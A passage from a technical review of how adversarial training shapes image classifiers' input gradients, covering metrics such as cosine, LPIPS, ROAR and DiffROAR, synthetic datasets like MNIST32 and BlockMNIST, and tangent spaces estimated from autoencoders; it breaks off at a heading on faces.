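When r is the image, the cosine also depends on where zero lies on the pixel scale. Take an image whose pixel values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. A gradient with the same value at every pixel has no spatial structure, yet its cosine with this image is 0.89. Subtracting the image's mean from every pixel reduces the cosine to 0. Anyone testing the margin account therefore has to state where zero lies on the pixel scale.

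Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that the cosine treats all pixels as active, although the gradients of robust models are close to zero at many of them. This can raise the chance level. If two unrelated vectors are both negligible outside the same 300 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, their typical cosine is 1/√300, or 0.058, about three times the usual figure. Two gradients can reach that level just because they are large in the same part of the image.

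### LPIPS

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares how a neural network responds to two images. According to *CLPIPS* (2026), it passes both images through a pretrained network such as AlexNet or VGG, normalises each channel of the activations at several layers, and averages the weighted squared differences over positions and layers. LPIPS is a distance, so lower values mean greater similarity. Srinivas and colleagues use the AlexNet version to compare gradients with diffusion-model scores, and they plot 1 − LPIPS so that higher values mean greater similarity.

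The chance level of LPIPS cannot be calculated from d, so it has to be measured, for example by comparing each gradient with the score at a different image. White noise is a weak baseline because almost any smooth pattern may look more like a score than noise does.

Srinivas and colleagues justify using LPIPS by its good match with human perception. The evidence for that match comes from ordinary images, and they do not test whether it holds for gradients. A gradient has positive and negative entries and no natural brightness scale, so one must rescale it before the network can process it as an image, and the rescaling can affect the LPIPS score.

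Recent criticism of LPIPS also concerns ordinary images, but it applies here too. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) points out that LPIPS depends on the underlying network and that an image can score well even if a small detail essential to a task is wrong. *CLPIPS* adds that a single global scale does not reflect whether a particular viewer cares more about colour, composition or content.

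LPIPS has a more basic problem as a test of the score account. The account predicts that two vectors are equal, but LPIPS does not measure whether they point the same way. A gradient and its negative have a cosine of −1, yet LPIPS may rate them as fairly similar because their edges are in the same places. Shifting a fine pattern sideways by one pixel can also greatly reduce the cosine while hardly changing the pattern's appearance. LPIPS is therefore better suited to testing whether gradients look like scores than whether they approximate them.

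### Inspecting large targeted perturbations

Kaur et al. and Ganz et al. used large-radius attacks towards a chosen class, which produce an image instead of a number. The usual control is the same attack on a standard network.

The test produces no number, so it has no chance level. A blinded version would have one, because viewers who did not know the target and had to choose among ten equally frequent classes would be right 10% of the time by guessing. Blinding matters because a viewer who knows that the target is a dog can find a dog in fairly weak evidence. A second classifier cannot safely replace the viewers, since adversarial examples often fool other classifiers too.

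The picture also depends on the attack. Kim and colleagues analysed only ℓ₂ attacks because these preserve the direction of the loss gradient, while ℓ∞ attacks alter it. The common ℓ∞ step keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. For a gradient with Gaussian entries, the cosine between the gradient and its sign vector is 0.80, and it is lower if a few entries dominate. A multi-step attack also combines gradients from a path of images, so a convincing final picture is weak evidence about the gradient at the original photograph.

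### Removing pixels and retraining

Other tests check whether the pixels with large gradients matter for classification. The simplest deletes those pixels and measures how much accuracy falls. However, images with deleted pixels are unlike anything in the training set, so accuracy may fall for that reason alone.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by retraining. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), ranks the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance and replaces the top fraction with the average colour. A new network then trains from scratch on the altered images. A larger loss of accuracy indicates a better ranking.

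A ResNet-50 was 76.68% accurate on intact ImageNet images. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks retrained on the altered images still reached 63.53%. This retrained accuracy is the chance level for that fraction of pixels, and it can only be measured by experiment. Hooker and colleagues found that ranking pixels by the plain gradient did no better than ranking them at random. Averaging the squared gradients of noisy copies of the image, or taking the variance of those gradients, did far better.

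KAR (keep and retrain) reverses ROAR by removing the least important pixels, so a good ranking should preserve accuracy. Kim and colleagues turned both tests into scores by plotting accuracy against the fraction of pixels removed and taking the area over the curve for ROAR and under it for KAR. They then subtracted the area for a random ranking, which gives both scores a chance level of 0. They used these scores to study how rankings change with attack radius.

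*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of explanation methods, judges that ROAR and KAR take a lot of compute but are among the more defensible tests, because they control for the change in the data. But retraining means the test evaluates new networks, not the one whose gradients supplied the ranking. If several pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. The removed area can also reveal the label, since a bird-shaped hole still indicates a bird. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this leakage and a variant of the test called ROAD, which reduces the leakage by filling the holes with noisy values interpolated from their surroundings.

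Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a flaw in the ROAR and ROAD scores that is especially relevant to robust gradients. Applying a Gaussian blur to importance maps before ranking the pixels improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, though some of the differences were small. Blurring uses no information about the network, so it cannot make a map more informative about it.

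The likely reason is the shape of the holes. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, Song and colleagues compared removing random pixels with removing one random rectangle of the same area. With half of each image removed, accuracy after retraining was 71% for scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle. With 90% removed, it was 62% and 5%. Neither mask depends on the classifier, so the chance level itself is very different for scattered and compact masks. A smooth gradient can therefore beat the scattered baseline without identifying anything the network uses.

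Bordt and colleagues' ROAR experiment on the digits supports the same conclusion. They ranked pixels by how far each pixel's axis lies in the tangent space, which requires no classifier. This ranking scored better than the gradient and every other explanation method they tried, so on those images a good ROAR score can come from the data's structure alone.

### DiffROAR on four benchmarks

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compare the two ends of the same ranking. They keep only the k% of pixels with the largest gradients, retrain and record the accuracy, then do the same with the k% that have the smallest gradients. (Here k is a percentage of pixels, not the dimension of a manifold.)

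DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A random ranking gives 0 on average. A negative value means pixels with small gradients are more useful for classification than those with large ones. Shah and colleagues tested k from 5% to 100% and averaged five runs. They used small fully connected networks for SVHN (house numbers) and Fashion MNIST (clothing), and convolutional ResNets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes.

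| Benchmark | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Two hidden layers | Positive for all k below 100% | Positive, and roughly 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
| Fashion MNIST | Two hidden layers | About the same as random for most k | Positive for all k below 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |

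The contrast also appeared in three other convolutional designs. At k = 20%, DiffROAR was about −5, 2 and 1 points for standard versions of DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 and VGG-11, and about 15 points for versions trained with an ℓ∞ radius of 6/255. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or momentum in retraining, or filling the removed pixels with noise instead of zeros, made no qualitative difference. Without retraining, the results were inconsistent, and even standard fully connected networks scored well.

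This is good evidence that adversarial training makes the size of the gradient a better guide to which pixels are informative. DiffROAR assumes that retrained networks use the same features as the original, so Shah and colleagues also built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the informative region is known. DiffROAR is uninformative when every pixel carries the same information. Smoothness may be less of a problem for DiffROAR than for ROAR, since both masks come from the same map, but Song and colleagues' experiments cover only ROAR and ROAD. DiffROAR uses only the ranking of pixels by gradient size, so it cannot show whether a gradient is tangent to the manifold or close to the score.

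### Choices that change the answer

Researchers differ in which gradient they measure. Bordt and colleagues and Shah and colleagues take the logit of the predicted class, while Kim and colleagues take the loss. For a given class i,

∇pᵢ = pᵢ ∇log pᵢ

and the loss gradient is −∇log pᵢ if i is the correct label. The gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the loss therefore all lie along one line. They have the same tangent fraction, and their cosines with a reference differ at most in sign. The logit gradient can point elsewhere, because it includes the part common to all the logits.

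Kim and colleagues expected most findings about either loss gradients or logit gradients to hold for the other, since the loss gradient is a linear combination of logit gradients. They need not, because any part common to all the logit gradients cancels in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. Shah and colleagues found the same DiffROAR pattern with both gradients on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, so for those networks the choice of gradient made little difference to the ranking of pixels.

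In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Srinivas and colleagues sum the logit gradients of all classes and compare the sum with the score of the data as a whole. Under the density reading of the logits, that score corresponds to the probability-weighted mean of the gradients, which for a confident network is almost the gradient of the predicted class. Weight decay could even bring the unweighted sum close to zero. They also compared single-class gradients with class-conditional scores and saw no qualitative difference. This is reassuring, but it doesn't explain why such different vectors should give the same result.

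Reversing the gradient's sign changes the sign of the cosine but leaves the tangent fraction the same. DiffROAR normally ranks pixels by the absolute size of the gradient. Shah and colleagues also tried a signed ranking, which multiplies each gradient entry by the sign of its pixel value. For a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the signed ranking did better than the absolute ranking when k was below 50%. The introduction to the paper's appendix says that signed gradients fail the test for both standard and robust models, but the detailed results contradict this, showing positive scores for robust networks on Fashion MNIST.

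**Normalisation.** Multiplying the whole gradient by a constant changes neither the tangent fraction nor the cosine, but rescaling the colour channels by different amounts can change both. Gradients differ by such a rescaling when a network standardises each channel separately and one researcher differentiates with respect to the raw input while another uses the standardised input. The gradient, the tangent space and any reference vector must all use the same pixel scale.

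The usual chance levels are for a random direction that looks like static. Tangent directions of image manifolds tend to be smooth, so a smooth gradient can exceed those levels even if it is unrelated to the image. Suppose the 10 tangent directions of the digits were all mixtures of the 64 smoothest patterns of a 1,024-pixel image. A random mixture of those 64 patterns would then have a tangent fraction of about √(10/64), or 0.40, which is four times the usual chance level.

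Bordt and colleagues enlarged the digits in one of their datasets to 256 × 256 pixels by interpolation, which lowered the chance level to 0.012 for a random direction in the full pixel space. Every tangent direction is an enlarged 32 × 32 pattern and therefore lies in the same 1,024-dimensional subspace. A random direction within that subspace has a tangent fraction of about 0.10, eight times that chance level.

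Two controls would help separate smoothness from alignment. The first blurs a standard network's gradient until it is as smooth as a robust network's, then recomputes the statistic. The second pairs each robust gradient with the tangent space or score of a different image, which keeps the gradient's smoothness but removes its match to its own image. If the blurred gradients do as well as the robust ones, or the mismatched pairs do as well as the true ones, the statistic is measuring smoothness.

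## Datasets built with a known manifold or a known signal

Nobody knows the data manifold's true tangent space at a photograph, or exactly which pixels determine the label, so some researchers have built datasets in which they fix one or the other in advance. With a known manifold, a low tangent fraction cannot result from a poor estimate of the manifold, and with known informative pixels, nobody has to judge by eye whether a highlighted pixel is informative.

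### Digits generated by a decoder

Bordt and colleagues created MNIST32, a set of 32 × 32 digits on a 10-dimensional manifold, as follows.

1. They trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Its encoder compresses an image to ten numbers, the latent code, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. Training also pushes the codes towards a standard Gaussian distribution, so decoding random Gaussian numbers produces new digits.
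2. They passed MNIST through the autoencoder and trained an auxiliary classifier to recover the original labels from the reconstructions. It was right for 96% of the test images.
3. They drew random codes, decoded them and let the auxiliary classifier label the results.
4. They kept each new image with probability p², where p is the auxiliary classifier's confidence. A digit with a confidence of 0.5 therefore survived only a quarter of the time.
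5. They computed the tangent space at each image from the decoder.

The last step is exact because every image has the form x = D(z), where D is the decoder and z the code. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the 1,024 pixels with respect to the ten code numbers. Changing one code number slightly moves the image along one column of J, and the result is still an output of the decoder. The ten columns therefore span the tangent space, and the projection onto it is

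P = J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ

The projection depends only on the span of the columns, not on their lengths, so a code number that hardly alters the digit counts as much as one that changes its shape completely.

A small convolutional network trained on MNIST32 was more than 99% accurate and had a mean tangent fraction of 0.31, compared with a chance level of 0.10. Adversarial training raised the mean to 0.68. Each training step used an attack with an ℓ₂ radius of 1, 4 or 8, chosen at random. These were strong attacks, as the largest radius is equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.25. The experiment does not show which radius was responsible for the improvement.

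One decoder generates all ten digits in MNIST32, so all classes lie on the same manifold. The posterior gradient is approximately tangent when classes share a manifold, which makes 1 a reasonable target for the tangent fraction.

Bordt and colleagues repeated the whole process ten times with new random seeds, retraining the autoencoder, the auxiliary classifier and the final network. In nine runs, the four explanation methods ranked the same as in the original experiment, with Input × Gradient the most tangent (0.40 in the original). In the tenth, no method seemed to improve on the plain gradient. The replications show that the statistic is fairly stable, but they do not repeat the comparison between standard and adversarial training because they cover only explanations of standard networks.

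On MNIST256, the version of the digits enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels by interpolation, tangent fractions fell for every method, and Bordt and colleagues conjectured that alignment becomes harder as √(k/d) shrinks. Enlarging the images leaves the manifold's shape unchanged but gives the gradient many more directions in which no image varies. Bordt and colleagues also used a different classifier, a ResNet-18, so image size may not explain the whole fall. SmoothGrad, which had not helped on MNIST32, improved on the plain gradient here. This is plausible if averaging removes fine-grained noise, because interpolated images and their tangent directions contain no fine detail.

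In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset with a known manifold without using a neural decoder. The dataset, FONTS, consists of the letters A to J from 1,000 Google fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Each step is differentiable, so one can search for the undamaged letter nearest to any altered image. For adversarial examples, the search almost always returned the original letter, so the distance to the manifold was nearly equal to the size of the attack. They concluded that adversarial examples leave the manifold almost at right angles.

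With the font and letter held fixed, the transformations have six degrees of freedom in a space of 784 pixels, so random noise would also be mostly normal to the manifold, with a tangent fraction of about 0.09. The finding shows that attacks on ordinary networks are mostly normal to the manifold, but not that they are more so than random directions.

### What ordinary training does to the gradient

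Bordt and colleagues also tracked the tangent fraction on MNIST32 during training. It started at chance, rose quickly early on, and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training avoided the decline. The standard network's decline therefore accounts for part of the final gap between 0.31 and 0.68.

In another run, they assigned the labels at random and trained for 3,000 epochs without dropout, which discourages memorisation. The gradients still became more tangent to the manifold than expected by chance. A network can therefore learn part of the manifold's structure from the images alone, so a tangent fraction above chance does not show that it has learned anything about the classes.

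The mechanism in linear models could explain the early rise. Updates to the first layer of a fully connected network are also weighted sums of training images, whatever the labels, and in a convolutional network they are sums of image patches. The input gradient is a combination of first-layer weights, so it gradually gains components along the directions in which the images vary.

The same mechanism leaves some directions untouched. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) analyses data on an exactly flat manifold. The network has one hidden layer of m units, which output zero when their input is negative. Training changes only the hidden units' weights, which start with variance 1/d. Each unit's output weight is fixed at ±1/√m.

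Let ℓ = d − k be the number of normal directions. As in a linear model without a penalty, the weights in these directions keep their starting values. If a fraction a of the units is active at x, the normal part of the gradient is a sum of am random vectors. Each has a squared length of about ℓ/d before the factor 1/m from the output weight, which gives

‖Q∇f(x)‖² ≈ aℓ/d

Melamed and colleagues prove that the squared length is at least half this value with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If k = 10, d = 1,024 and half the units are active, the normal part is about 0.7 long, however much training data is used. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights can shorten it. In principle, adversarial training can too, because adversarial images lie outside the subspace and so produce updates in the normal directions.

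This extends the argument about linear models to a nonlinear network, but it cannot be the whole explanation for noisy gradients. A leftover from the starting weights, with roughly constant length, does not easily explain why alignment on MNIST32 declines late in training. Shah and colleagues tested the role of the starting weights on SVHN, Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 by comparing each network's gradients before and after standard training. The trained gradients were at least ten times larger than the initial ones and uncorrelated with them. At that scale, the leftover would make up at most about 1% of the squared length. These networks were trained with a penalty on large weights, which would have shrunk any leftover.

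### Accurate classifiers with normal gradients

When the geometry is known, we can also see why an accurate classifier can have gradients normal to the manifold. Bordt and colleagues' counterexample uses a curve along cube edges. In three dimensions, the curve goes from (−½, 0, 0) to (½, 0, 0), then to (½, 1, 0), (−½, 1, 0) and (−½, 1, 1), and returns to the start by a detour. The label is the sign of the first coordinate, x₁. A narrow gap around x₁ = 0 separates the classes, and slightly rounded corners make the curve smooth.

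The proof builds on a result by Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach that if training a very wide two-layer network converges, it converges to the classifier with the largest margin. For this curve, a largest-margin classifier needs only two kinds of hidden unit, one that responds when x₁ is positive and one that responds when it is negative. The classifier's output rises with x₁ at the same rate on both sides of the gap and doesn't depend on any other coordinate.

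At (0.5, 0.5, 0), for example, the curve runs parallel to the second axis. Moving along this edge never changes the label, so the correct output is constant along it and the classifier's gradient is normal to the curve.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a more extreme case, in which the two classes are concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. The ideal classifier depends only on the distance from the centre. Its gradient is normal to both spheres and parallel to the input vector, so its tangent fraction is 0 everywhere and the absolute cosine between gradient and input is 1. A random direction has a tangent fraction of 0.999, because 499 of the 500 dimensions are tangent to the sphere. A high tangent fraction on this dataset therefore indicates poor training.

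Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and found no errors on 20 million test points. They then ran PGD, keeping every step on the sphere, and found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. They did not measure tangent fractions, but these errors mean that the network's output must vary along the manifold, where the correct output is constant. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial vulnerability lies entirely off the manifold. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

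*Two Gaussians.* Kim and colleagues used a two-dimensional dataset to test their conjecture that robust training removes the tilt of the decision boundary. They drew 3,000 points for each class from two long, thin Gaussians and trained a small network on them. The network classified every test point correctly, but its boundary was tilted along the thin direction, and attacks pushed points away from the data. Adversarial training with an ℓ₂ radius of 0.25 reduced the tilt, and a radius of 0.5 reduced it further. Attacks then moved points towards the other class. The paper's appendix gives the same mean for both classes, which is evidently a misprint.

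A tilted boundary is not necessarily a mistake. Suppose the class means are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and each class has variance 0.1 along the first axis and 0.001 along the second. The first axis is then approximately the tangent direction. For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b trained with squared error and the penalty λ‖w‖², the gradient is proportional to

(2/(0.1 + λ), 0.2/(0.001 + λ))

| λ | Direction of gradient | Tangent fraction | Error rate |
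|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 10) | 0.10 | 4 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | (5, 1) | 0.98 | 6 in 10,000 |

The classifier without a penalty is optimal for these classes. It relies on the thin direction because the means differ only slightly there, but by a lot relative to the variance. Removing the tilt makes the gradient tangent, but it moves the classifier away from the optimum and raises the error rate. Kim and colleagues therefore showed one way robust training can produce tangent gradients, but they did not show that these gradients approach the posterior gradient.

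Shah and colleagues take the toy experiment to show that robust training aligns the boundary with the difference between the class means. They also object that this does not hold beyond two dimensions, citing a theoretical analysis by Ilyas and colleagues.

### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

Shah and colleagues designed BlockMNIST so that the location of the signal is known, rather than the shape of the manifold. Each image consists of two 28 × 28 blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The null block contains the same square with two diagonals in every image. The signal block is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

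Standard and adversarially trained networks were both 99.99% accurate. Blanking out the null block left almost every prediction unchanged, which confirms that the decisions depended on the digit. Yet standard networks had large gradients in both blocks, while the gradients of adversarially trained networks were concentrated on the digit and close to zero in the null block. Shah and colleagues found this difference in both a fully connected network and a ResNet-18, and also with other pairs of digits and with all ten.

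They proposed that the gradients of standard networks highlight places where the signal appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they built BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always at the top. Standard networks trained on it had large gradients on the digit and small ones on the null block. This is a good control because only the variation in position changed. They also measured the share of the pixels with the largest gradients that fell in the null block, which would be 50% by chance because the blocks are the same size. This share was much higher for standard networks than for robust ones, and standard networks had a lower share when trained on BlockMNIST-Top than on BlockMNIST.

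The gradient is correct even when it shows leakage. A standard network has learned to detect digits in both positions, so adding digit-like strokes to the null block would affect its output, and the gradient reflects this. It is misleading only if read as a map of what determined the prediction. Leakage also appeared with occlusion, which covers patches of the image and measures the change in output without using gradients, so the network is also sensitive to changes of ordinary size.

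Shah and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simplified dataset that they could analyse exactly. Each input is a row of blocks. One block, chosen at random from the first half of the row, contains a fixed pattern multiplied by the label, +1 or −1. All other blocks contain only slight noise. For a very wide two-layer network, they proved that there is a largest-margin classifier whose loss gradient has the same non-zero length in every block of the first half and is zero in the second half. The gradient thus distinguishes blocks that can contain the pattern from blocks that never do, but it does not show which block contains the pattern in a given input.

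In the smallest version, an input is ten numbers, all zero except for a single +1 or −1 among the first five. The sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is equally large in all five positions. An attacker who can change every number by 0.35 defeats this classifier easily, because five changes of 0.35 add up to 1.75, more than the signal of 1. A robust network can instead apply the following function to each of the five numbers before adding them:

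h(t) = max(t − 0.35, 0) − max(−t − 0.35, 0)

This function outputs zero for any value between −0.35 and 0.35. The attacker can no longer use the four empty positions, and the signal still contributes at least 0.30 after the attack. On a clean input, the gradient is now zero everywhere except at the signal.

In Shah and colleagues' experiment, standard and adversarially trained networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved in the same two ways, although both were 100% accurate. The example shows how robust training can suppress leakage, but it does not support one account over another, because the robust gradient is also parallel to the input, as the margin account predicts.

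### A letter as distractor

Srinivas and colleagues adapted BlockMNIST to test whether robust networks ignore a distractor, the letter "A". They placed the letter above or below each MNIST digit at random, and trained a standard and an adversarially robust ResNet-18 to recognise the digit. They then added noise to either the digit or the letter and measured how far the output moved in each case. The ratio of these two changes in output measures how well the network ignores the letter relative to its overall sensitivity.

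The standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust network. For very small noise, this test compares the squared lengths of the gradient in the two regions, so it is a numerical version of inspecting BlockMNIST heatmaps. It also shows that leakage is a matter of degree, since a gradient can be clearly visible on the distractor while most of its squared length lies on the digit.

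Srinivas and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that robust gradients follow the signal and not just the data manifold. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities. The "A" is identical in every image apart from its position, so no small change to it stays on the data manifold. A gradient tangent to the data manifold would therefore be zero on the letter even if the network did not distinguish signal from distractor. The same is true of the square in BlockMNIST. A better test would use a distractor that varies smoothly and independently of the label, such as a second handwritten character in many styles. The data manifold would then have tangent directions within the distractor, and a gradient confined to the signal would have no component along them.

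### From generated images to photographs

Artificial datasets are best suited to refuting general claims and demonstrating mechanisms. A single accurate classifier whose gradients are normal to the data manifold refutes the claim that accuracy guarantees alignment, even if its data are unusual. The improvement on MNIST32 shows that adversarial training can raise the true tangent fraction, but it does not establish the same for photographs, which differ from MNIST32 in several important ways.

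The tangent directions of a decoder are smooth because the decoder is a smoothly varying function with few inputs, and its digits are softer than scanned handwriting. This makes it especially easy to mistake smoothness for alignment on MNIST32. In photographs, small movements of sharp edges and fine textures produce tangent directions with fine detail.

Generated images also contain no sensor noise. A camera adds a small random error to each pixel, so real photographs vary slightly in all d directions, and ordinary training updates the weights in all of them, unlike in Melamed and colleagues' model. They support their assumption of a flat manifold by observing that 95% of the variance lies in 216 directions for CIFAR-10 and 153 for MNIST. But the remaining 5% of CIFAR-10's variance is spread over 2,856 directions, and as the two-Gaussian example shows, a classifier can make good use of directions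 in which the data hardly vary.

The classes of MNIST32 are also unusually tidy. The labels came from a neural network, and the selection step removed many ambiguous digits. The classes are certain to lie on one manifold because they share a decoder, whereas for photographs a common manifold is only an assumption.

More realistic generated images would not easily solve these problems. Bordt and colleagues point out that the best variational autoencoders need nearly as many latent dimensions as the image has pixels, which would raise the chance level of the tangent fraction to almost 1. For CIFAR-10 and medical images, they therefore gave up exact tangent spaces and estimated them using autoencoders with fewer latent dimensions.

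## Tangent spaces estimated from autoencoders and GANs

The true tangent spaces for photographs are unknown, so researchers train a generative model on similar images and use its tangent spaces instead. The model is usually an autoencoder or a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator turns random codes into images while a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones. The resulting tangent spaces belong to the surface of images the model can produce, which may differ from the surface near which photographs lie.

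### From a decoder to a projector

An autoencoder maps a photograph x to a code z of k numbers and decodes it into a reconstruction D(z) that resembles x but is not identical to it. The Jacobian J is the d × k matrix of derivatives of the reconstruction's pixels with respect to z. As with MNIST32, its columns span the tangent space, but at D(z) rather than at x. A GAN has no encoder, so its tangent spaces are easiest to compute at images it has generated.

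The singular value decomposition writes the Jacobian as J = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors and Σ contains k singular values. Moving the code slightly along the i-th column of V moves the image along the i-th column of U, and the i-th singular value is the ratio of the two distances. If every singular value is positive, the first k columns of U form a basis of the tangent space. Calling them U_k, the projector is

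P = U_k U_kᵀ

This equals J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ, the formula used for MNIST32.

The matrix JJᵀ, where J is the generator's Jacobian, also maps gradients into the tangent space, but unlike a projector, it multiplies the component along each tangent direction by the square of its singular value. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) works through a case where JJᵀ arises, in which a program searches for a code that lowers a classifier's loss L. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀ∇L, so a small step of size η moves the image by about −ηJJᵀ∇L. If the singular values are 10 and 0.1, JJᵀ turns a gradient with tangent components (1, 1) into (100, 0.01). Applying JJᵀ again gives (10,000, 0.0001), whereas applying a projector twice has the same effect as applying it once. A "tangent fraction" computed with JJᵀ could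 exceed 1.

The true projector has the opposite weakness. As on MNIST32, it gives full weight even to directions in which the image hardly changes. One could use the singular values to find these directions, drop them, and lower k accordingly.

Yi, Lai and Li (2026), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, estimate tangent vectors without derivatives. They vary one number in the code at a time, decode several nearby values, and take the main direction in which the decoded images differ. Doing this for every number gives k tangent vectors. These are not perpendicular, so the projector again needs the factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹, with the new vectors as the columns of J.

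Both methods need a lot of computation or storage for large images. Bordt and colleagues' published code runs one backward pass per pixel value, or 3,072 passes for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Peng and colleagues needed about 30 GB to store the tangent spaces of roughly 2,700 face images of only 64 × 64 pixels.

### How far attacks leave the manifold

Kim and colleagues made an early measurement on real images without computing tangent spaces. They trained a separate VAE-GAN, a variational autoencoder combined with a GAN's discriminator, for each dataset, with 10-dimensional codes for MNIST and Fashion MNIST and 128-dimensional codes for CIFAR-10. They defined an image's distance from the manifold as the ℓ₂ distance between the image and its reconstruction. They got the same results when, instead of using the encoder, they searched for the nearest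 image the decoder could produce.

Kim and colleagues attacked standard and adversarially trained classifiers with PGD and discarded attacks that failed to change the prediction. On all three datasets, adversarial examples for the robust networks lay closer to the manifold than those for the standard networks, and stronger adversarial training brought them closer still. They concluded that adversarial training confines the loss gradient to the image manifold.

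The measurement does not fully support the conclusion, because the attacks were very large. Their radius was 12 with pixel values between −1 and 1, which on CIFAR-10 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 11% of its range. The largest ℓ₂ radius used to train the CIFAR-10 networks was 1.6. Kim and colleagues also treat the difference between the adversarial example and the original as the loss gradient, although a 40-step attack combines the gradients of many images.

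Distance is also an insensitive measure. If the manifold were flat and contained the original image, a perturbation of length 12 with tangent fraction T would end at a distance of 12√(1 − T²) from the manifold. That distance is 11.8 for a tangent fraction of 0.2 and 11.0 for 0.4. A random perturbation of the same length would end about 11.7 from a flat 128-dimensional manifold in CIFAR-10's pixel space. Kim and colleagues compared the adversarial examples with clean test images but not with random perturbations, so their results show that standard and robust networks differ, but not how either compares with chance.

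Yi and colleagues measured angles instead. For a standard VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, adversarial perturbations made an average angle of 74° (whose cosine is 0.28) with the tangent space at the original image, with a range of 57° to 81°. A random direction makes an angle of about 77° with a 144-dimensional tangent space and 73° with a 256-dimensional one, so whether the perturbations were closer to the tangent space than chance depends on the size of the autoencoder's code.

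### Reconstructed photographs and medical scans

For real images, Bordt and colleagues passed a dataset through an autoencoder, kept the original labels, and trained a classifier on the reconstructions. Each reconstruction is an output of the decoder, so the training images lie exactly on the surface used to compute the tangent spaces.

They did this for four datasets. The first was CIFAR-10, with codes of 144 numbers and a VGG16 classifier. The second contained handwritten letters and digits in 60 classes, enlarged to 128 × 128 pixels. The third contained chest X-rays, which a ResNet-18 classified as normal or pneumonia with 89% accuracy. The fourth contained photographs of the retina, which another ResNet-18 classified as healthy or diseased with 92% accuracy.

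Bordt and colleagues report that the plain gradient had a higher tangent fraction than a random vector on every dataset. The margin was small on CIFAR-10, where the mean in the sample used for their user study was 0.27, compared with a chance level of 0.22. The gradient's squared length per dimension was about 1.6 times as large in the tangent space as in the normal space. For Input × Gradient, which had a tangent fraction of 0.43, the ratio was about 4.6.

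The X-ray result is less secure because the paper gives its chance level as 0.20, while the stated sizes imply 0.35. The X-rays may have been copied into three colour channels, since the ResNet-18 had first been trained on colour photographs. That would triple d and make the chance level 0.20, but the paper gives the images a single channel. For the retina scans, the stated sizes (k = 6,272 and d = 150,528) do imply the paper's chance level of 0.20.

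Adversarial training with ℓ₂ attacks raised the mean tangent fraction on every dataset where Bordt and colleagues tried it. They give exact means only for MNIST32, so for photographs and scans the size of the effect is less well documented than its direction.

### Noise along and across the manifold

Srinivas and colleagues tested the classifier's response to noise instead of projecting its gradient. Their procedure for CIFAR-10 was as follows.

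1. Train an autoencoder with codes of 128 numbers and use it to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image.
2. Draw a random noise vector u and split it into its tangent part Pu and its normal part Qu.
3. Scale each part to the same fixed ℓ₂ length.
4. Add one part at a time to the image and record ‖f(x + noise) − f(x)‖, the length of the change in the classifier's vector of outputs.

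They repeated the test with several noise lengths and with networks trained at many robustness strengths. They found that robust training first reduced the response to off-manifold noise and only later the response to on-manifold noise.

Srinivas and colleagues define the outputs as class probabilities, which don't change when all the logits shift by the same amount. However, probabilities also change little under noise when a network is very confident. It is therefore safest to compare the effects of tangent and normal noise on the same network, rather than the effects of normal noise on two different networks.

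The tangent noise also differs from the variation in real images. Projecting pixel noise gives all 128 tangent directions equal weight on average. Adding noise to the code and decoding it would weight each direction by its singular value, so the directions in which the decoded image changes most would dominate. A classifier could be robust to one kind of on-manifold noise and sensitive to the other.

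### Faces

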